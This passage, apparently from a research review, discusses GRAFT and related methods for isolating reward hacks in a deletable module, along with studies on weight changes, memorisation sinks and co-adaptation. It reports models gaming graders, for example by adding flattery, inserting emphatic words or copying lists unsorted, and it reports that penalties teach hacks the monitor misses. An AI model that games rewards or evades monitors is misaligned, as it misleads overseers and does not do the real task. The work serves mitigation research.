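| Add three-digit numbers | Insert emphatic words | 14.7% | 2.8% |
| Sort a list | Copy it unsorted | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Answer questions about objects | Insert emphatic words | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Name a city's country | Insert emphatic words | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Answer in a given persona | Add flattery | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Penalising flagged hacks, or leaving them out of training, produced models that hacked almost entirely in ways the monitor missed. GRAFT did not teach the full network to avoid detection in any of the tasks. Deleting the forget adapter left a model that hacked less than those trained with any other method and was still better at the tasks than before training.

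In some of these tasks, the full network kept producing missed hacks throughout training. Crowding out cannot explain GRAFT's success there, so inoculation or absorption must have contributed. In some runs, hacking by the retain adapter alone fell only after the full network's reward had stopped rising. Stopping training at that point would have left more of the hack in the kept weights.

GRAFT also used the monitor as a penalty to some extent. About a fifth of all attempts came from the retain adapter alone, and flagged hacks in those attempts lost 2 points of reward. In a separate test, Ward and colleagues replaced these attempts with "anchor" attempts on prompts where hacking was impossible. The retain adapter still did not hack, even with 16 ordinary attempts for each anchor attempt. But the anchor attempts may have caused some or all of the improvement on the tasks.

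The researchers simulated a weaker monitor by having it flag only 50, 25 or 10 per cent of the hacks it could normally detect. GRAFT led to less hacking than the penalty at every level, though it often did worse on the task. In several tasks, it still reduced hacking considerably when the monitor flagged only 10 per cent of those hacks.

A penalty can fail when only a tenth of hacks are flagged. In the addition task, emphatic words could earn up to 0.3 points, but a 2-point penalty applied at that rate subtracts only 0.2 points per hack on average, so hacking can still increase the total reward. GRAFT does not need the average penalty to exceed the reward, but it does need enough flagged examples for the forget adapter to learn the hack.

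The addition task was also the one where GRAFT left a hack rate of about 60 per cent after the researchers swapped the flagged and missed hacks. The large number of missed hacks at the start cannot fully explain this, because the monitor also missed 80 per cent of the initial hacks in the household-objects task, and GRAFT still worked there.

How the hacks develop during training may explain the difference. The researchers designed the tasks so that an unrestricted model would mainly learn hacks that the monitor could detect. Swapping the categories in the addition task probably made training favour a hack that the monitor missed. Such hacks would then have become common first and crowded out the flagged ones, leaving few examples to train the forget adapter. If so, developers cannot judge a monitor only by the share of hacks it catches before training.

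### Where reinforcement learning changes the weights

These experiments trained only adapters. When developers train a whole network, reinforcement learning tends to change it in a different pattern from supervised training. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that reinforcement learning changed only 5 to 30 per cent of the parameters. These were spread across nearly all of the weight matrices, and runs with different data or algorithms changed many of the same parameters. Mukherjee and colleagues suspect the main reason is that the training text is close to what the model would already produce.

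*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the apparent sparsity comes from the number format. Models often store weights in bfloat16, a low-precision format that rounds away very small changes. After allowing for this format, 36 to 92 per cent of stored weights did not change in reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 per cent in supervised training. At a higher learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared.

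The location of the changes varied less than their number. Zhu and colleagues compared five training runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, the sets of changed weights had an overlap of 0.55 to 0.60, where 1 means identical sets, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The extra overlap disappeared when they rotated the original weights without changing the network's output. This suggests that the arrangement of the original weights strongly influences where later changes occur.

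If hacks follow the same pattern, ordinary reinforcement learning would spread them across most of the network, partly in the same weights that learn the intended task. Developers then could not expect to remove the hacks by deleting a small set of existing weights. This is an inference, because neither study separated the changes that caused hacking from those that improved honest performance.

Training may barely change the features a hack uses. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) measured the directions that represented three concepts, including taking shortcuts, in a model's internal activity. After training on LeetCode problems, with or without a loophole, each direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original. The model had apparently learned to use an existing concept differently. A module could therefore learn when to activate a shortcut that the frozen network already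 contains.

*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the weight changes in a hacking run and a clean run of a three-billion-parameter model. For each weight matrix, it measures how closely the main direction of change at step 20 matched the one at step 80. The average similarity was around 0.8 in the clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in the hacking run. In the layers with the least agreement, similarity sometimes fell below 0.1.

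Researchers took a few supervised training steps on clean data, then restricted later reinforcement learning updates to the main output directions of the resulting parameter changes. Without this restriction, the model reached a high rate of reward from hacking within about 50 steps, and its true performance was zero after two passes through the data. With the restriction, hacking took much longer to appear and true performance stayed above 0.5.

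This preliminary study suggests that restricting the direction of updates can slow the learning of a hack even when every layer continues to learn. It does not show that hacks have a direction of their own, since the updates in the hacking run may have changed direction only because the model had begun to learn a second behaviour.

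## Why does removing the module sometimes fail or do damage?

Deleting a module can go wrong in three ways. The always-active weights may have learned the misbehaviour too, so it survives. They may have come to depend on the module, so the network works badly without it. Or the module may have learned part of the intended task, which is then lost along with the misbehaviour.

Deleting the module can cause the same error whether the always-active weights had come to depend on it or it held part of a useful skill. Let a and b now stand for the outputs of the always-active weights and the module on an ordinary prompt, where no hack is possible. Suppose the correct output is 0, but learning to hack has left b at 0.5. Training with both parts on moves a to −0.5 to cancel b. Deleting the module then leaves an error of 0.5, although the module contributed nothing useful. Now suppose the correct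 output is 1 and each part has learned half of it. Deleting the module again leaves an error of 0.5, this time because the module held half of a useful skill.

Much of the research on this damage concerns memorised text, where the module is supposed to hold word-for-word copies of training documents.

### Why memorised text is hard to cut out

If training stored each behaviour in its own neurons, developers could train normally, then find and delete those neurons, without setting a module aside. Ghosal and colleagues tested whether this works on a model with 344 million parameters. Its training data contained 20,000 children's stories that appeared once and 100 that each appeared 128 times. In another version, they attached strings of random word-pieces to the repeated stories.

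Of the two existing methods used to find the neurons responsible for the repeated text, one worked very well on the random strings but poorly on the ordinary stories. With both methods, removing ordinary stories also did more damage to the model's predictions on new stories than removing random strings did.

They attribute this to gradient descent's tendency to reuse features the model already has. In certain two-layer linear networks, training ends at the solution whose weights have the smallest sum of squares. Suppose a model uses three features, each with strength 0.1, and must change its output by 2 to memorise a document. Storing the whole change in a new feature, which no other document uses, adds 4 to the sum of squares. Spreading it equally over the three old features and a new one adds 0.5 to each, which raises the sum by only 1.3.

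Ghosal and colleagues proved that training does not end at the solution that stores the text separately. The proof assumes that the existing features are weak and can implement the change easily, which may not hold for every document. A hack that rewrites a test file relies on ordinary coding skills, so it probably resembles the stories more than the random strings.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent and less discouraging result. In the billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open models, setting at most two in every 100,000 parameters to zero stopped the model from reproducing a set of memorised passages, with little effect on other text. But Eichin and colleagues counted a passage as memorised only if the model reproduced 32 word-pieces exactly, so one wrong word-piece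 counted as removal. Ghosal and colleagues measured the loss, which also detects partial memory.

### How strict masking creates dependence

Ghosal and colleagues next tried to force the separation with gradient masks. Repeated stories updated only a set of memorisation neurons in each layer, and all other stories updated only the remaining, general neurons. This division is stricter than GRAFT's, in which unflagged attempts update both adapters.

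The masked model predicted new stories much worse than a normally trained one, even with all its neurons on. The general neurons had learned nothing from the repeated stories, which also contained useful information about language. Switching off the memorisation neurons made the predictions even worse, and this extra damage grew as training continued.

Removing the module can do damage because a mask blocks gradients but not outputs. The memorisation neurons still respond to ordinary stories, and the general neurons learn to correct for that response. Researchers call this mutual adjustment co-adaptation.

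Ghosal and colleagues proved that it happens in a two-layer linear network with a fixed first layer and a second layer that starts at zero. The network sees the memorised example once and then takes N steps on other examples. They compared this network, after deleting its memorisation weights, with one that had never seen the example. For an input x, the outputs of the two differ by at least

**N × γ × (1 − γ)^N × c² × ‖x‖**

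Here γ is the learning rate, ‖x‖ is the size of the input, and c is the smallest similarity between any two training inputs, which the theorem assumes is positive. So isolating the memorised example in its own weights does not guarantee that deleting those weights gives the same model as never training on that example.

The paper summarises the theorem as a difference that grows in proportion to N, the number of training steps. The full expression grows only until N is about 1/γ, where γ is the learning rate, and then shrinks towards zero. At a learning rate of 0.01, that turning point comes at about 100 steps. But the expression is a lower bound, so the real damage need not shrink with it. In the opening example, if b stays at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.01, a reaches −0.32 after 100 steps and eventually settles at −0.5.

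### Neurons that are active only for their own documents

Memorization sinks do not use gradient masks. In the story experiment, 70 per cent of the neurons in each MLP layer are shared and run on every document. The other 30 per cent form a pool of sinks. Each document's identifier switches on a fixed selection of about 30 per cent of the pool, so a repeated document always uses the same sinks. Every neuron that is active on a document learns from it, and the developers switch off the whole pool after training.

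The pool of sinks is much smaller than the number of documents, so each sink is used for many documents. Because the active sinks keep changing, the shared neurons have less opportunity to adapt to any one of them.

The shared neurons in this design can memorise a document, but they lose what they have memorised because updates from other documents interfere with it between repetitions. The sinks are off for most other documents, so those updates interfere less with what the sinks have memorised.

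Suppose a document appears every 40 steps, and each appearance adds 1 to its memory in both the shared neurons and the sinks. Each of the 39 other documents removes 0.02 from whichever of the two groups is active. The shared neurons are always active, so they lose 0.78 before the document returns and keep 0.22. The sinks are active for only 30 per cent of the other documents, so they lose about 0.23 and keep 0.77.

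Ghosal and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified layer. Over m training steps on other documents, the shared neurons' score for the memorised next word falls by at least γ × m × ε × p, where ε is the minimum similarity between the neurons' activity on the memorised document and on the others, and p is the lowest probability the model can give the word. For the sinks, m counts only the steps on which they are active.

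Once the sinks can predict a document, the remaining error is small, so the shared neurons also get only a weak signal to relearn it. Consistent with this, the loss on the repeated stories, measured with the shared neurons alone, started to rise late in training because these neurons were forgetting text they had learned earlier.

Deleting the sinks did not remove all of the memorisation. With the sinks off, the loss on the repeated stories rose from near zero to about two-thirds of its level in a model that had not memorised them. The model still predicted new stories about as well as one trained normally.

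Ghosal and colleagues also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on one and two billion tokens, mostly web text with 5,000 children's stories mixed in. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between repeated and new stories. At both sizes, predictions on new stories were at least as good as those of a model that had seen each story only once.

The method needs repeats of a document to carry mostly the same identifier. It still worked when repeated documents had the wrong identifier 10 per cent of the time, but it isolated memorised text much less well at 50 per cent. Wrong identifiers differ from the missing labels that Shilov and colleagues studied, because a wrong identifier sends a document to other sinks rather than to the whole network. Isolation also failed when each document activated 70 per cent of the pool, as the interference account predicts.

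A later version gives each source of text its own selection of sinks. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) trained a billion-parameter model this way on about six million Wikipedia articles in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*. Each layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks, 100 of which were active for any given article. To remove an article, they replaced its sinks with those of the most similar other article, so that 100 sinks were still active, as in training. The model lost facts found only in the removed article and kept facts that other articles also contained, much like a model retrained without that article. When they made the selections overlap more, slightly more of the removed facts remained in the shared neurons.

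### Does interference really cause forgetting?

Eichin and colleagues' study of Pythia provides an independent test of this account, although none of its models had sinks. They compared memorised passages that appeared more than five times in the training data with those that appeared five times or fewer. At saved points in training, they simulated an update and measured how much each part of the update would raise or lower the loss on each passage.

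From about step 256 until the end of training, updates from other text and weight decay both pushed the model towards forgetting the frequent passages. These passages apparently needed repetition to restore what other updates kept erasing, as Ghosal and colleagues had proposed.

The rare passages showed almost no such effect. Other updates were close to perpendicular to the changes that had stored these passages, so the passages remained stored without repetition. This is consistent with the theorem, because the guaranteed loss is proportional to the similarity ε and disappears when ε is zero. But the result means that always-active weights can retain something that appeared only a few times in training if later training does not disturb it.

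Forgetting was also weaker in larger models. Memorised text may therefore fade less reliably from shared neurons as models grow, although Ghosal and colleagues found a better balance between removal and damage in their larger models. Eichin and colleagues' measurements are approximate because they leave out Adam's running average of past gradients and estimate Adam's scaling.

A reward hack may not fade from the shared neurons even where memorised text does. The sink theorems assume that no other document has the same next word as the memorised document, so every other update lowers that word's score. A hack that works on many prompts violates this assumption, because each success reinforces the same behaviour. Such a hack is more like the facts that appear in several Wikipedia articles, which survived in the shared neurons.

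In reinforcement learning, the model also keeps producing the hack, so it may never go long enough without it to forget it. A module that already produces the hack weakens the gradient that would teach it to other weights, but doesn't create a gradient that would remove it from them. The always-active weights could therefore keep whatever they learned before the module took over. In some of Ward and colleagues' small tasks, the retain adapter hacked less late in training, but the penalty for flagged hacks could explain this, so it isn't clear evidence of passive forgetting.

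### When the rest of the network adapts to any gate

Dependence also occurs in networks whose parts learn together without gradient masks. In *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention*, Aquino-Michaels (2026) added small gates to a language model with 31 million parameters. At each position, the gates reduced the influence of some earlier word-pieces. In one version the gates learned along with the model, and in the other they stayed at their random starting values.

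After 50,000 steps, the model with learned gates had a perplexity of 48.7, and the model with random gates had 49.8. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word-piece, so lower is better. A model without gates reached 37.3.

The gates could learn something useful. When Aquino-Michaels froze an ordinary trained model and trained only the gates, perplexity fell from 46.9 with random gates to 37.3, with almost all of the drop within 500 steps. In joint training, the rest of the network seems to have adjusted to whatever gates it had, which left little for better gates to improve. The network had about 80 times as many parameters as the gates, and Aquino-Michaels suggests this imbalance contributed.

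Experiments on Qwen3-1.7B, a larger model, support this explanation. With all 28 attention layers frozen, perplexity was 42.3 with random gates and 10.7 with learned gates. With eight of the layers trainable, it was 17.4 with random gates and 10.5 with learned gates. Most of the difference between random and learned gates disappeared because the network had learned to work with random gates.

A component can be hard to replace once the rest of the model has adapted to it. Aquino-Michaels took two finished models, one trained without gates and one that had adapted to gates, and trained new gates to pick out the most important positions in each. The new gates did this about equally well in both models, but when they removed all the other positions, perplexity was 48.6 in the model trained without gates and 601.6 in the other. Part of this damage may come from the change in the type of gate,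 because the old gates had only weakened positions, while the new ones removed them completely.

Aquino-Michaels calls this effect "routing absorption". The large network takes over work that the small gate was supposed to do, which makes the gate's own contribution less important. Cloud and colleagues use "absorption" for nearly the opposite effect, in which the small designated module takes over learning that might otherwise have gone to the rest of the network. That helps developers who want to delete the module.

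Random variation during training did not reliably prevent dependence. When Aquino-Michaels used a new random mask on every forward pass, the model's perplexity without any mask was 78.2, about twice that of an ordinary model. The model had never been trained without a mask.

### Training the network without its module

To address this, developers use anchor updates, in which they regularly switch the module off during training and train the always-active weights alone, in the configuration they intend to deploy.

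In the opening example, the correct output is 0, the module contributes 0.5, and half of the passes now run without it. If b is fixed at 0.5, a settles at −0.25, and the output is wrong whether the module is on or off. If b can also learn from the ordinary passes that include it, only a = 0 and b = 0 give the correct output with the module on and off. Likewise, for a useful skill with a correct output of 1, the only solution is a = 1 and b = 0, so anchor updates also move the skill out of the module.

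Some supervised methods train the network with the module absent for part of the time. Shilov and colleagues set the forget parameters to zero when running text known to be clean. Roland and colleagues train on general text both with and without a module. In their story experiment, they switched on a randomly chosen module for half of the general batches, so that the network's performance would depend less on whether modules were present. Using modules too often on general text worsened performance on both general and specialised subjects. With at most one module on, the finished model predicted general stories as well as an ordinary model that had completed 94 per cent of its training. The equivalent figure for separate models trained on filtered data was 96 per cent.

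The evidence for GRAFT is mixed. In the arithmetic game Countdown-Code, Ward and colleagues found no significant difference between training with and without anchor updates. They suspect anchors would become essential in longer training. The run had only 200 steps, and the frozen base model could already write coherent answers, so the adapters had limited opportunity to start depending on each other.

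In the six small tasks, leaving out anchor updates did much more harm. Deleting the forget adapter then reduced performance on the intended task to near zero in two of them and to below the original model's level in a third. Average hack rates stayed about as low as with anchors, although a low hack rate means little if the network can no longer do the task. The anchors' main benefit was to keep the network working.

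In the third task, the base model was frozen, so losing a skill learned by the forget adapter should have returned performance to roughly its original level. A fall below that level suggests that the retain adapter's changes did harm when it ran alone, which is the sign of dependence. Ward and colleagues also suggest that lost skills may explain why GRAFT often does worse than a reward penalty on the intended task, because unflagged honest attempts train both adapters.

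### Finding anchor tasks without hacks

An ideal anchor task allows no hacks but teaches skills that carry over to the target task. In the arithmetic game, Ward and colleagues used LeetCode problems as the anchor task for only 64 of every 1,088 attempts. They acknowledge that developers may struggle to find hack-free tasks, since a developer who could easily rule out hacks would have less need for GRAFT.

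Even for the small tasks, it was hard to design anchors that differed meaningfully from the target task but still improved performance on it. The substitute was the target task itself with a penalty for flagged hacks. This worked, but it brings back some of the pressure to hack in ways the monitor misses.

Their other substitute, anchoring on only the prompts where hacking was impossible, requires developers to identify such prompts in advance.

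In the supervised experiment with recorded coding sessions, the anchors were a few unfiltered sessions, many of them hacks. Ward and colleagues consider a little misbehaviour acceptable here because the dataset is fixed. In reinforcement learning, a rewarded hack in an anchor update makes the retain adapter more likely to hack in the next one, so a few hacks could grow into many.

A hack in an anchor update is also more harmful than the same hack elsewhere, because the module is off and cannot reduce the residual. Suppose that the module produces 0.9 of a hack and the always-active weights produce none. A missed hack then leaves a residual of 0.1 in an ordinary update and 1 in an anchor update, so the always-active weights receive ten times the gradient in the anchor update. By this calculation, hacks in 1 per cent of updates could train the always-active weights to hack about as much as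 the same hacks in 10 per cent of ordinary updates.

Ward and colleagues suggest using easier problems as anchors, because developers may be able to check that these contain no hacks. This would require skills learned on easy problems to carry over to hard ones. They did not test it.
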